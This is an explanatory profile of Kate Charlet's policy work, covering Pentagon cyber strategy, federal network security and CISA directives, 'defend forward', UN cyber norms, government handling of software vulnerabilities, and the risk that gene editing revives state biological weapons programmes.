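# Kate Charlet on cyber, biotechnology and AI policy

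## Career, the 2015 Pentagon cyber strategy and federal networks

Katherine (Kate) Charlet is a specialist in technology and security policy who has worked for the US Department of Defense, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (a foreign-policy think tank in Washington) and Google. Her subjects include cyber conflict, biological weapons, deepfakes, machine learning and privacy. Her record is of interest because she has argued about the security of new technology at all three employers, and each has its own reasons for wanting or resisting rules. The documents that carry her name are better evidence of her views than those her employers issued while she worked there.

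Charlet has a bachelor's degree in molecular biology from Princeton and a master's in strategic studies from Johns Hopkins. According to *Katherine Charlet*, her staff biography at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, before moving to cyber policy she researched science and security at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, worked on Pentagon teams on Afghanistan strategy, and was director for strategic planning at the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defence policy. In her last government job, she was principal director and acting deputy assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy at the Pentagon. By 2017 she had spent a decade in government.

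On 17 July 2017 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace named Charlet the first director of its Technology and International Affairs Program. According to *Carnegie Names Director for New Technology and International Affairs Program* (2017), she would lead the programme with George Perkovich, the endowment's vice president for studies. They would continue the existing Cyber Policy Initiative, directed by Ariel Levite and Tim Maurer, and start new work on AI and biotechnology. Charlet stated a broad aim, to capture "the promise of evolving technologies while mitigating their risks", and the programme's later work on gene editing and deepfakes was much more specific. Carnegie takes no institutional positions on policy, so the work she signed there represents her own views.

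Her title at Google varies from one biography to the next. American University Washington College of Law's *Kate Charlet* lists her as director for data governance. IAPP's *Kate Charlet*, a speaker page of the International Association of Privacy Professionals that lists talks up to 2025, gives "Director, Privacy, Safety and Security, Government Affairs and Public Policy", as does FOSI's *Kate Charlet*, from the Family Online Safety Institute. The longer title is the best guide to her present job, and the data governance title is probably an earlier one. Her team covers privacy, security, children's policy and government access to data. It is one of Google's policy "centres of excellence", which, according to Google's job advertisement *Privacy Policy Senior Manager*, also develop "strategies and positions for Google's regulatory and political engagement". Her unit's work therefore includes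 making the company's case to regulators, which is relevant when reading Google's 2024 paper on generative AI and privacy.

### The 2015 strategy

Four terms recur in her work on cyber policy. A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, which may be backed by law or only by other states' reactions. Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack. Deterrence by punishment discourages an attack by threatening to penalize the attacker, while deterrence by denial discourages it by making it unlikely to succeed. Punishment depends heavily on attribution because a government cannot retaliate against an attacker it has not identified, but denial depends on it much less because strong defenses hinder any attacker.

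*The Department of Defense Cyber Strategy* (Department of Defense, 2015), a 33-page document released on 23 April 2015, used both kinds of deterrence. CSIS's *2015 DOD Cyber Strategy* describes it as a fuller and more detailed version of the department's 2011 strategy. A recent example of a cyberattack at the time was North Korea's November 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which disabled thousands of the company's computers and was probably retaliation for a satirical film.

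The department gave itself three missions. It would defend its own networks and data, which already made up the vast majority of its operations in cyberspace. It would be ready to defend the country against cyberattacks "of significant consequence". It would also supply cyber capabilities for ordinary military operations, such as by disrupting an enemy's military networks during a conflict. To do this, it was building a Cyber Mission Force of nearly 6,200 people in 133 teams.

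Five strategic goals followed:

1. Build and maintain forces ready for cyber operations.
2. Defend the department's network and data, and reduce the risks to its missions.
3. Be prepared to defend the homeland and vital US interests against disruptive or destructive attacks of significant consequence.
4. Keep cyber options available for controlling escalation and shaping a conflict.
5. Build alliances that deter shared threats and add to international stability.

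Under the third goal, whether the military would step in depended on the "consequence" of an attack. The department said this might include loss of life, significant damage to property, serious harm to US foreign policy, or serious economic impact, but it set no numerical threshold. The president and the national security team would judge each case on its facts. If the president or the secretary of defense gave the order, the military could conduct cyber operations to blunt an attack that was imminent or under way. As a matter of principle, the United States would first seek to exhaust network defence and law enforcement options, and it would operate under what the department called a "doctrine of restraint".

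A case-by-case test leaves the president room to respond and avoids publishing a threshold that attackers could safely stay just below. It also leaves most hostile activity outside the military's second mission. A few weeks after the strategy appeared, the government disclosed that intruders had stolen records from the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel agency. The breach eventually affected nearly 22 million people. Nobody died and nothing was destroyed, so it is hard to say whether the theft met the test. For lesser intrusions, the Pentagon pointed to diplomacy, sanctions and prosecution, and cited the US indictment of five Chinese military officers for stealing companies' intellectual property. Dissatisfaction with how little these measures did to stop steady, low-level intrusion led to the 2018 policy of "defend forward", which meant disrupting hostile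 cyber activity at its source, outside US networks.

To deter cyberattacks, the Department of Defense combined a threat to respond "at a time, in a manner, and in a place of our choosing" with better defences and resilience, meaning the ability of systems to keep working after an attack gets through. The department acknowledged that private companies own and operate more than 90 percent of the networks and infrastructure of cyberspace, and that it has no power to make organisations outside its authority resilient. Defence and resilience therefore depended largely on organisations the Pentagon did not command, including civilian agencies.

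It is unclear how much Charlet contributed to the 2015 strategy. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace credits her with managing the development of the Defense Department's cyber policy and strategy while she was acting deputy assistant secretary. That describes an office's work over a period and does not establish that she wrote the 2015 text, which is best read as the department's policy.

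She also held senior advisory roles with three expert bodies, two of them task forces of the Defense Science Board, which gives the Pentagon outside technical advice. The Task Force on Cyber Deterrence concluded in 2017 that for at least five to ten years the most capable adversaries would be able to attack critical infrastructure faster than the United States could secure it. It recommended deterrence campaigns tailored to each adversary and a core of military strike systems able to survive a cyberattack. The Task Force on Cyber as a Strategic Capability urged the Pentagon to move beyond tactical uses of cyber operations and treat them as a strategic tool. The presidential Commission on Enhancing National Cybersecurity, which reported in December 2016, recommended that government and industry work more closely together and that the government further consolidate its own networks and replace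 their old technology faster.

### A hundred agencies, each managing its own risk

In April 2018, nine months after she joined Carnegie, Charlet turned to the civilian side of federal cybersecurity. She published a primer, *Understanding Federal Cybersecurity*, through the Belfer Center at Harvard, where her former Pentagon colleague Michael Sulmeyer ran the Cyber Security Project. *Government in the Crosshairs* (Charlet 2018), a companion piece for Carnegie, drew nine recommendations from the primer.

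More than 100 federal agencies run networks that serve millions of employees and hold personal data on millions of Americans. Each agency manages its own risk and installs its own security, and Charlet judged that they had been unable to keep up with the threat. She proposed that agencies share services and consolidate routine IT, that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) improve its ability to spot threats across all of them, and that each agency head remain answerable for the agency's own missions. She did not recommend putting one department in charge of everything, because she thought full centralisation would limit the agencies' ability to develop quick solutions to their own problems.

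There is a decent argument for going further, because government networks connect to one another and an intruder can start with the weakest agency. The Cipher Brief's *Keeping the Role of the White House Cyber Security Coordinator in Perspective* made this point in the same year, and reported that the White House budget office had just rated 74 percent of federal agencies as at risk or at high risk. But uniformity has risks too. In the SolarWinds compromise of 2020, attackers got into several federal agencies through one widely used network-management program. Charlet's middle position looks reasonable in light of both, though it leaves open how the centre would get an agency to act when it does not.

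Charlet thought the attention of agency leaders explained much of the difference between agencies that performed well and those that performed badly. She argued that when a department head or deputy is engaged, the agency is much more likely to spend its money strategically, the officials who run its programmes have to take security seriously, and the chief information officer gets the power to enforce standards. In other agencies, that officer may have little authority. Her observation as a practitioner is plausible, but cause and effect are hard to separate because an agency with an engaged leader may also have more money and better staff. As a modest remedy, she proposed giving busy non-experts better tools for seeing their risks, like the Pentagon's cybersecurity scorecard.

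Two of the nine recommendations apply Pentagon thinking to civilian agencies. The government had been telling agencies to list and protect their high-value assets, but Charlet pointed out that an attacker could stop an agency from doing its job by disrupting a system not on the list. She wanted each agency to start from its core functions, trace the networks they rely on, and plan to keep the functions going during an attack on those networks, much as the 2015 strategy had asked military commands to do. She also wanted benchmarks based on the adversary. Some functions would have to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, while others might be impossible to secure fully against Russia or China and would need a government strategy of deterrence. She cited the deterrence task force's similar approach.

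In her primer, Charlet listed lack of money as the first obstacle. Congress had appropriated $100 million for an IT modernisation fund in the 2018 fiscal year, about 3 percent of the $3.1 billion that the Obama administration had roughly estimated was needed. She also cited two related obstacles, a rigid budget cycle and congressional oversight so scattered that no single body had the full picture.

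Her most hopeful evidence was the "cyber sprint", a 30-day push in 2015 (her primer dates it to 2016) in which the White House told every agency to review and tighten its security after the personnel-records breach. She called the measures modest but successful. She told MeriTalk, a government technology news site, that the sprint showed it can be effective to "rally the Federal government" and set achievable, separate milestones. In the primer she included a condition that turned out to matter: agencies can make progress "when held accountable for discrete milestones".

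### Binding directives, eight years on

The fifth recommendation concerns binding operational directives, which are orders that require civilian agencies to take specific security steps. In 2014 Congress gave DHS the power to issue them, and Charlet noted that the department had used it only six times by April 2018. She saw some value in the restraint, since it gave each order more weight, but she asked for a plan for when and why DHS would use the directives.

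Early results supported Charlet's interest in the directives. Congress's audit office, the GAO, reviewed the five in force at the end of 2018, looked closely at 12 agencies, and found that carrying them out had often strengthened federal cybersecurity. Agencies also reported progress in securing or replacing vulnerable network devices after a 2016 directive.

That restraint has since ended. In February 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which now issues DHS's orders, told agencies to replace firewalls, routers and similar devices that no longer receive security updates, with deadlines of 12 to 18 months, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace End-of-Support Edge Devices Within 18 Months* (2026). The order targets the old technology Charlet had complained about. In June CISA (2026) issued Directive 26-04, which harmonises two earlier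 patching orders and ranks flaws by risk. Agencies must now give the shortest deadlines to flaws such as those that attackers already exploit or that affect systems exposed to the public internet, and may put off the rest. One of CISA's reasons was that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks on unpatched systems. In 2018 Charlet had hoped that automation would favour defenders, but warned that it would also bring new threats.

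Deadlines can now be as short as two days. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that on Tuesday 27 October 2026, CISA gave agencies that long to deal with flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. CISA's merging of old orders and ranking by risk look a good deal like the plan Charlet asked for.

In December 2024 CISA ordered agencies to adopt a set of secure settings for their cloud software by June 2025. According to Starks (2026), in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders*, the DHS inspector general found that 88 of 102 agencies had not adopted all the mandatory settings. In February 2026 the number was still 78. These counts treat an agency that missed one setting the same as one that missed most of them, but the gaps included two basic protections, multifactor authentication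 (a second proof of identity at login) and the blocking of outdated login methods. CISA's *Cybersecurity Directives* states that federal agencies must comply with its directives, with exemptions for national security systems and some military and intelligence ones, but the inspector general concluded that CISA lacks the authority to require full and timely compliance.

This result complicates the simple version of the sprint lesson, because the cloud order had specific requirements and a deadline, and most agencies still missed it. One possible reason is that patching a known flaw is a smaller job than changing how a whole department logs in. Another is that the White House was watching in 2015, in the aftermath of a scandal, and agencies faced no comparable pressure to meet the cloud deadline. Charlet's primer had listed the uneven effectiveness of the means for enforcing action by "nonperforming"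 agencies as one of five systemic problems, but her fifth recommendation, a plan for using directives, did not address it.

In October 2026 a coalition urged CISA to issue a directive on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves, after hackers had attacked the water sector that summer. Starks (2026) reported in *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* that government auditors had already found that agencies had not taken the security steps required of them for such systems. A new directive would run into the same noncompliance unless the White House budget office or Congress imposed some consequence for ignoring it.

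## Cyber conflict and international cyber norms

Charlet thought 2018 was in many ways a watershed for the United States in cyberspace. *How the U.S. Approach to Cyber Conflict Evolved in 2018* (Charlet 2018), her essay for the magazine World Politics Review, lists the year's main developments: Washington revised its cyber strategy, loosened the limits on military cyber operators, responded to large-scale global attacks, and dealt with "chilling" intrusions into its critical infrastructure (the power, water and other systems a country depends on).

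Charlet saw clear progress in indictments and attribution. The Justice Department announced one indictment of foreign individuals for state-linked hacking in 2014 and at least eight in 2018. Few of the accused were ever likely to appear in an American court, but she suggested that over the long term, talented young hackers may turn down government work if it would stop them from travelling to the United States and Europe or doing business there. She conceded that indictments rarely change a country's policy and that nobody yet had the data to judge their effect. Her caution was sensible, because the number of indictments is little evidence of whether they deter hackers.

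Attribution had changed more. When the US government publicly blamed North Korea for the 2014 Sony attack, such statements were rare. By 2018 governments were much more willing to name an attacker, and to do so jointly, as several did when they blamed Russia for NotPetya, destructive software that spread around the world in June 2017. Charlet valued joint statements partly because a government that has publicly accused an attacker is more likely to follow up with other measures.

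### From the 2015 strategy to "defend forward"

The White House and the Pentagon each issued a cyber strategy in September 2018. *Midterm Assessment* (2019), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, described the White House's government-wide National Cyber Strategy as a move away from prioritizing law enforcement. The new approach balanced law enforcement with deterrence and "persistent engagement", which means near-constant contact with adversaries in cyberspace. The Pentagon's strategy, which replaced its 2015 one, introduced the phrase "defend forward".

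The policy departed from the 2015 approach in several ways:

- **Threshold.** The Pentagon no longer looked only to attacks of significant consequence. It now included, in words that the Carnegie Endowment (2018) quoted, "activity that falls below the level of armed conflict".
- **Timing.** Operators would disrupt hostile activity as part of everyday competition, without waiting for a crisis or an imminent attack.
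- **Approval.** An Obama-era directive had required senior officials from several departments to review significant operations. President Trump replaced it in August 2018 with a process that gave the Pentagon more freedom to act.
- **Adversaries.** US leaders had usually discussed Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as a group. The Pentagon now put China and Russia first.

Charlet reviewed the document within days, in The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon's Cyber Strategy*. She thought the controversy over operating abroad was misplaced, because the US military operates abroad in every domain and other agencies lead at home. She considered the change in timing "far more notable" and supported it, arguing that many small campaigns add up to a major risk.

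But she also saw dangers in more frequent operations, which would create more chances for mistakes and could make cyberspace less stable over a few years. A department absorbed in daily skirmishes might also neglect to prepare for a major war. As acting deputy assistant secretary, she had shared the Pentagon's frustration at how hard it was to take even reasonable action, but she had since worried that "the pendulum would swing too far in the other direction". She called the document bold, even hawkish, but forgave its "occasional chest-thumping", citing Michael Sulmeyer's point that other countries were escalating anyway.

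Because of these worries, she wanted bolder and better-funded work on resilience, as the Defense Science Board had recommended in 2017, and a much stronger case for working with allies to share information and coordinate responses. She also wanted the Pentagon to prove that it could produce "useful and calibrated capability". She did not say how anyone outside the Pentagon could tell whether the capability was calibrated, or at what point forward operations would create the instability she feared. Both are hard to judge because most of the operations are secret.

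### Does constant contact restrain adversaries?

According to *Conflict in Cyberspace* by HCSS, a Dutch strategic studies centre, supporters of persistent engagement expect it to thwart operations by anticipating adversaries and exploiting their weaknesses. They also expect it to reinforce deterrence by making operations more burdensome for adversaries. The best-known example came around the November 2018 midterm elections, when US Cyber Command cut the internet connection of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll factory" that spread political disinformation. The Cipher Brief's *Taking Down Russian Trolls is My Kind of Cyber Attack* praised the operation for its simplicity, since it was meant to stop an opponent's attack and had little to do with signalling. But the operation had one target and a short, obvious window, which most state hacking does not offer, so it is weak evidence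 for a permanent campaign against China or Russia.

Critics fear that adversaries will hit back harder. The Atlantic Council's *Preparing the next phase of US cyber strategy* (2022) warned that defending forward may encourage more dangerous behaviour. The record so far is mixed. A Cato Institute paper that argued for restraint said US cyber operations against North Korea's missile programme before 2017 had avoided escalation but failed to stop the programme.

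*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) frames the dispute better by asking how cyber operations escalate conflicts under particular geopolitical conditions, rather than whether they do. In calm periods a hack can reduce tension by giving an angry government a milder option than force, but in a crisis the same hack may look like preparation for war. If that is right, the lack of escalation in calm years is only modest evidence that forward operations would not cause escalation in a confrontation over, say, Taiwan.

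Allies have a separate complaint, which is that disrupting an attack "at its source" can mean breaking into a machine on their territory, because attackers often work through rented or hijacked servers in other countries. The German Marshall Fund's *Offense as the New Defense* suggested that NATO may need clearer agreements to regulate offensive operations within the alliance. Oxford Analytica's *US aggression risks deepening cyber conflict* judged that Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the closest US intelligence partners, were unlikely to copy Washington's approach. Charlet had called the Pentagon's treatment of partnerships "uninspired", and this evidence suggests that it was a serious gap.

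### The eleven UN norms

The Pentagon also endorsed a ban on damaging civilian critical infrastructure in peacetime. Charlet found this reassuring but insufficient. She noted that the White House had talked more about imposing consequences than about norms since a round of UN expert talks failed. She dated the failure to 2016, but it came in 2017, according to ICT4Peace's *The year that cyber peace became non-binding*.

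The ban came from an earlier and more successful round. In the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), experts from 20 states, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms. All UN member states then agreed by consensus to be guided by the report, as a United Nations (2021) draft records. Three of the norms give the flavour:

- A state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity, contrary to its obligations under international law, that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its use.
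- A state should not harm another state's computer emergency response teams, which help victims deal with attacks, or use its own teams to carry out attacks.
- A state should not knowingly allow others to use its territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts.

The wording leaves states a lot of room to argue that they have complied. A state that secretly gains access to another country's power grid but leaves it running has arguably not yet damaged or impaired anything. A government can also deny that it knew what hackers on its territory were doing. The experts added that the norms do not limit any action that international law otherwise permits. The norms are meant to set out what the international community expects, so that states can assess one another's activities and intentions.

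Martha Finnemore, a political scientist, explained why a state would follow a rule that nobody can enforce in a paper for Carnegie's cyber norms project, which predates Charlet's arrival. *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* (Finnemore, 2017) starts from a standard definition of a norm as "a collective expectation for the proper behavior of actors with a given identity". Because the expectation must be collective, the US government did not create a norm when it spoke out against hacking for commercial gain. One began to form only when China, Britain and other members of the G20 signed on.

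Members of a group feel pressure to follow its shared expectations, even ones they dislike, because they want to keep their standing. Finnemore compared this to wearing a necktie. The pressure is stronger when a norm specifies exactly who should do what, because others can then point to a breach. She classed "information ought to be free" as a principle rather than a norm because it assigns no duties to anyone. She did not think a treaty would necessarily work better. Saudi Arabia has joined the convention against discrimination against women, and governments have spent decades evading human rights obligations they formally accepted.

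Norms can also grow out of habit, because behaviour that nobody challenges comes to seem normal. Finnemore cited the 2014 indictment of five Chinese hackers as an example of a government trying to prevent this. On her account, the indictments that Charlet welcomed could be useful even if they never led to an arrest. But by the same logic, if the United States defends forward by routinely operating inside other countries' networks, it helps to make that normal too.

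### Software flaws that governments keep secret

Another of the 11 norms is that states should encourage the responsible reporting of software vulnerabilities. But intelligence agencies and militaries have a strong reason not to report the ones they find. If a government keeps a "zero-day" (a flaw unknown to the software's maker) secret, it can use the flaw to break into an adversary's systems. Everyone who uses the software, including the government's own citizens, then remains exposed.

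The US government weighs these interests through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies decide whether to tell the maker about a flaw or keep it secret for a time. The government published the charter on 15 November 2017. The same day, Charlet, Romanosky and Thompson (2017), in *It's Time for the International Community to Get Serious about Vulnerability Equities*, welcomed the charter and went on to discuss other countries. US intelligence officials had told Congress that more than 30 countries were adopting offensive cyber capabilities. Very few of these countries had explained how they handled zero-days. Britain's signals intelligence agency reportedly disclosed more than 20 flaws in 2016 but said little about how it decided which to disclose, or whether it kept others for offensive use.

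Charlet, RAND researcher Sasha Romanosky and former Carnegie junior fellow Bert Thompson proposed three steps for any country that uses zero-days. The country should openly acknowledge that it weighs security gains against the benefit of disclosure, include officials who represent commercial, infrastructure and public cybersecurity interests in every decision, and talk to outside experts about how the process works. They did not ask other countries to copy the American model, and they accepted that Russia and North Korea might ignore the proposal.

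These requests are modest and procedural. A government could take all three steps and still keep every flaw it found secret, because the proposal contains no presumption in favour of disclosure and no time limit. Charlet and her co-authors also recognised that equities processes focus on the flaw and neglect how governments protect the tools they build to exploit it. That danger was already clear in 2017, when the NotPetya attackers used a leaked US National Security Agency exploit months after Microsoft had released a patch.

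A week later, *Rules of the Road* (Franklin and Wilson 2017) argued for legislation, which would be harder for a later administration to drop than a charter. *The Future of Vulnerabilities Equities Processes Around the World* (Schwartz 2019) still counted zero-days among the most difficult dilemmas governments face.

### When core interests are at stake

The main objection to cyber norms is that states drop them when the stakes are high. In *Geopolitics keeps overruling cyber norms, so what's the alternative?* (Breaking Defense, 2022), Laura G. Brent argued that norms will always struggle against the core interests of states, and that cyberspace is now bound up with those interests. Lucas Kello (2021) blamed Western leaders for repeatedly warning about attacks and then failing to punish them. Hoffman, Hollis and Ruhl (2020) were not much more hopeful in *Cyber Norms Processes at a Crossroads*,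 written in Carnegie's own programme. They traced the problem to the structure of cyberspace and the incentives of states, which more diplomacy cannot easily change.

Louise Marie Hurel replied in RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*, a 2025 collection from a British defence think tank. She argued that UN diplomacy works by building a shared set of references that states can later use against one another. France cited violations of the norms in its first public attribution of a cyberattack, and Czechia has done the same. Brent, too, accepted that negotiating norms has value, because it makes governments explain how they see a problem.

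The reply shows that norms give accusers a common standard, but not that any state has called off an operation because of one. In February 2025 the United States condemned China at a UN session for establishing access to critical infrastructure around the world. China's delegate asked the Americans in response to affirm that they had never done the same. Both governments evidently thought the charge was worth making, which suggests that the expectation is real, but neither gave any sign that it would stop such operations.

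### The UN process since 2017

After the 2017 failure, the UN ran two rival processes, a new expert group and a working group open to all members. A second working group met from 2021 to 2025. *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credits the second group with creating a global directory of government contacts for cyber incidents and designing a permanent successor.

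States adopted the group's final report by consensus on 11 July 2025, after cutting a good deal from it. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, they left out a voluntary checklist for putting the 11 norms into practice. They also cut previously agreed language on international law in exchange for dropping a reference to a possible cyber treaty, which Russia, China, Iran and several others want. Many other states say existing law is enough. The loss of the checklist was a pity, because it would have given governments a concrete way to show how they had acted on norms they accepted ten years earlier.

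The successor, called the Global Mechanism, holds a plenary meeting and convenes two thematic groups each year, with a review conference every five years. At its first substantive plenary, from 20 to 24 July 2026, states were still arguing about a rule that lets a single government block an outside organisation from taking part, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. States have also been slow to agree on how international law applies in cyberspace. By October 2026, only 37 states, fewer than one in five UN members, had published positions on the question, according to Khotcholava's *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (2026).

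AI was among the main worries at the July plenary. Delegations including France, Japan and Brazil said it automates the discovery of software flaws and lets attackers with few resources do more. In 2018 Charlet had criticised the Pentagon for saying little about future threats and asked how it would deal with small, uninhibited groups using AI-driven hacking tools. Such groups have no diplomatic standing to lose, so the UN norms can influence them only through the governments of the countries where they work.

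## Gene-edited weapons, deepfakes and machine learning at Carnegie

Charlet studied molecular biology before she went into defence policy, and she drew on both fields in *The New Killer Pathogens* (Charlet 2018), an April 2018 article for the magazine Foreign Affairs. She asked whether gene editing would tempt governments to revive old biological weapons programmes or start new ones. Gene editing means changing an organism's DNA at chosen points, and a tool called CRISPR had made it much faster and more accurate. She concluded that the danger was real but smaller than many people feared, and that governments still had time to reduce it.

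### Why states gave up biological weapons

Only six countries have publicly admitted developing biological weapons since 1945, though Charlet thought the evidence was enough to suspect a dozen or more. These weapons are attractive because many pathogens exist in nature, the equipment is the same as for medical research, and an attack can look like a natural outbreak. The United States began its programme in 1942 as a deterrent, but its researchers came to value agents that would sicken people temporarily without killing them. Soviet planners considered attacks on crops, and Stalin considered using plague to assassinate the Yugoslav leader Tito.

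Charlet gave largely practical reasons why most states stopped. Symptoms take time to appear, which limits a pathogen's use on a battlefield, and the target population can protect itself with vaccines. Wind, terrain or a wrong dose can ruin a large attack. She cited W. Seth Carus, an expert on biological warfare, for the view that only the United States and the Soviet Union ever learned to spread agents reliably over a large area.

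The disease can also spread back to the attacker's own side. Japan's biological attacks on China in the late 1930s and early 1940s killed between tens of thousands and several hundred thousand Chinese, by unverifiable estimates, and probably well over a thousand Japanese. Britain stopped developing offensive capabilities in the late 1950s, partly because of disappointing tests. President Nixon ended the much more advanced American programme in 1969, partly because he was unsure that it added to national security.

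### What gene editing changes

Charlet thought gene editing was more likely to loosen the limits on lethality than any of the other old constraints. An edited pathogen might spread faster, cause worse illness or resist treatment. If it spread well enough on its own, an attacker would have less need for the dispersal equipment that few countries had mastered. She added that older genetic engineering could already produce such changes with more effort, and that nobody knew whether the extra potential would persuade a government to start a programme. Vladimir Putin had given one worrying sign in 2012, when he hinted to his defence minister that he should plan for weapons based on new principles, including genetics.

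A disease that needs no sprayer is also harder to keep away from the attacker's own soldiers and citizens, so this kind of improvement would worsen the problem Japan had. Charlet did not discuss this drawback.

She was more doubtful about weapons aimed at one person or one ethnic group. She cited the biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall, who had pointed out that governments have far easier ways to assassinate people and that any ethnic target would overlap genetically with other populations. But Charlet did not dismiss such weapons, because white-minority governments had already used or studied biological weapons in racial conflicts. Rhodesia's intelligence agency put cholera into wells in the 1970s, and South Africa's Project Coast, which began in 1981, is thought to have looked into biological means of assassination.

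Charlet argued that gene editing would hardly change how hard it was to hide a biological weapons programme. It had never been very difficult, since the equipment has legitimate uses and international oversight is weak.

She also thought people overstated the effect on cost. She cited a Vanderbilt University scientist who said in 2014 that a job which once took 18 months and about $20,000 now took three weeks and about $3,000. That is a huge improvement for a laboratory, but it matters much less to a government considering a weapon, because biological weapons were already far cheaper than nuclear ones and editing is only one step. The state must still pay to manufacture the agent, turn it into a weapon and deliver it, and CRISPR does little to lower those costs.

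Charlet worried that lower cost, easier access and greater effectiveness might together lead small and rogue states to reconsider biological weapons, even if they failed to sway the major powers. This is slightly at odds with her playing down the savings, and production and delivery are likely to be hardest for a state with few resources. Her reasoning makes the most sense for countries without nuclear weapons, which might gain quite a lot more from a somewhat better pathogen than nuclear-armed countries would.

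### Why she expected deterrence to hold

The main legal barrier is the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*, the ban covers agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful or protective justification. It does not prohibit biodefence programmes. The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibits the use of biological weapons. The convention had 180 parties when Charlet wrote and 190 by the end of 2025, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*.

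Charlet accepted that the treaty had no meaningful enforcement mechanism. In her view, it was valuable because it had helped establish a norm that gives other states a reason to punish violators. She predicted that any state that used biological weapons "would meet severe reprisal", and that even small-scale use would make it a pariah. If North Korea or Syria used such weapons, she argued, the United States and its allies would almost certainly respond with force.

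She also argued that a state caught misusing gene editing could cut its own companies, researchers and patients off from the medicine and agriculture that the technology makes possible. This would deter only countries that stand to benefit from the technology, so she wanted the benefits to be affordable and widely available. All of these deterrents depend on attribution. Investigators might not be able to tell whether somebody had edited a pathogen, but she thought a government would still have to worry that spies would expose what it had done.

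Charlet accepted that gene editing raised the risk from terrorists, who do not feel bound by norms. But she concentrated on states because a state programme could set off arms races and wars as well as produce deadly weapons.

She therefore proposed that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council lead a joint statement praising the potential of gene editing and pledging to use it only for non-hostile purposes. She also wanted governments to get better at detecting outbreaks, creating countermeasures and tracing an attack to its source, which is largely deterrence by denial. An international biological security strategy would help them share information and money. She complained that Washington was moving the wrong way. It had spent $5.4 billion on Ebola in 2014, after the outbreak had begun, and the White House now proposed to cut $80 million from two sets of preparedness and infectious-disease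 programmes at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

Spending on detection and countermeasures is the strongest part of the plan because it is useful even if nobody ever attacks. COVID-19 appeared less than two years later. Scientists produced vaccines within a year, but governments were still arguing about the virus's origin long afterwards, which suggests that attribution is the hardest of the three capabilities to build.

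### How the argument has held up

In an early response, *The new bio-weapon risks* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Eaves (2018) pointed to a difficulty with the treaty's reliance on purpose. She noted that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, openly invests in biotechnology. Such agencies call their work defensive, she wrote, but defensive and offensive research "can look quite similar". The U.S. State Department (2025) also finds it hard to separate permitted health and defence research in Iran from work the treaty would prohibit. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026), which oversees US intelligence, judged that adversaries probably keep offensive chemical and biological programmes partly because they believe the United States and its allies have them.

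Charlet wrote that no country was "openly" pursuing biological weapons, an important qualification. The State Department's 2018 compliance report covered only Russia on this subject, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2019), but the next year's report added other countries. By April 2025 the department assessed that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes. It also thought that Iran still intended to research biological agents for offensive purposes, and it had concerns about Chinese military research on toxins.

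North Korea, which the department says can use CRISPR, is the kind of state Charlet worried about, but Russia is not. The department thinks Russia absorbed the Soviet programme and never dismantled it, and that North Korea has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s, so neither case shows that gene editing tempted a government back to weapons it had given up.

Her claim about reprisal has fared worse. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands* (2026) blamed Russia for poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in an Arctic prison in 2024, and said it had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’* reported that the poison was epibatidine, a dart-frog toxin, and that Russia denied the accusation. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and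 two laboratories over this case and the 2018 Novichok nerve-agent attack in England, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

This fell far short of the severe reprisal she expected "even on a small scale". The case is an imperfect test because it involved one victim and a toxin that cannot spread from person to person, and because Russia was already under heavy sanctions for invading Ukraine. Even so, it suggests that the punishment depends heavily on who the violator is. Charlet gave North Korea and Syria as examples of states that would face force, but she did not say what would happen to a permanent member of the Security Council with a large nuclear arsenal.

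US intelligence officials appear to see a norm that is strong against mass attacks and weaker against smaller ones. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence expects Moscow to keep respecting the norm against large-scale use unless the war in Ukraine changes significantly. But it says most states with chemical or biological programmes have developed weapons for tactical purposes such as targeted killings. It also lists falling confidence in "credible consequences" among the reasons more countries may seek weapons of mass destruction. Gronvall's point about assassination looks sound, because the known cases involve nerve agents and toxins, not viruses tailored to the victim's genes.

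Enforcement of the treaty has barely changed. Members have only a political duty to declare their biological activities each year. More than 110 of the 186 members did so in 2024, and Russia consistently reports that it has "nothing new to declare" about its biodefence research. A working group has spent four years trying to strengthen the convention. In August 2026, with five negotiating days left, its members were still divided over controls on the transfer of biological materials and technology, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

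When the last session opened on 7 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the convention still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). A path towards verification and a body to assess new science are under discussion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*.

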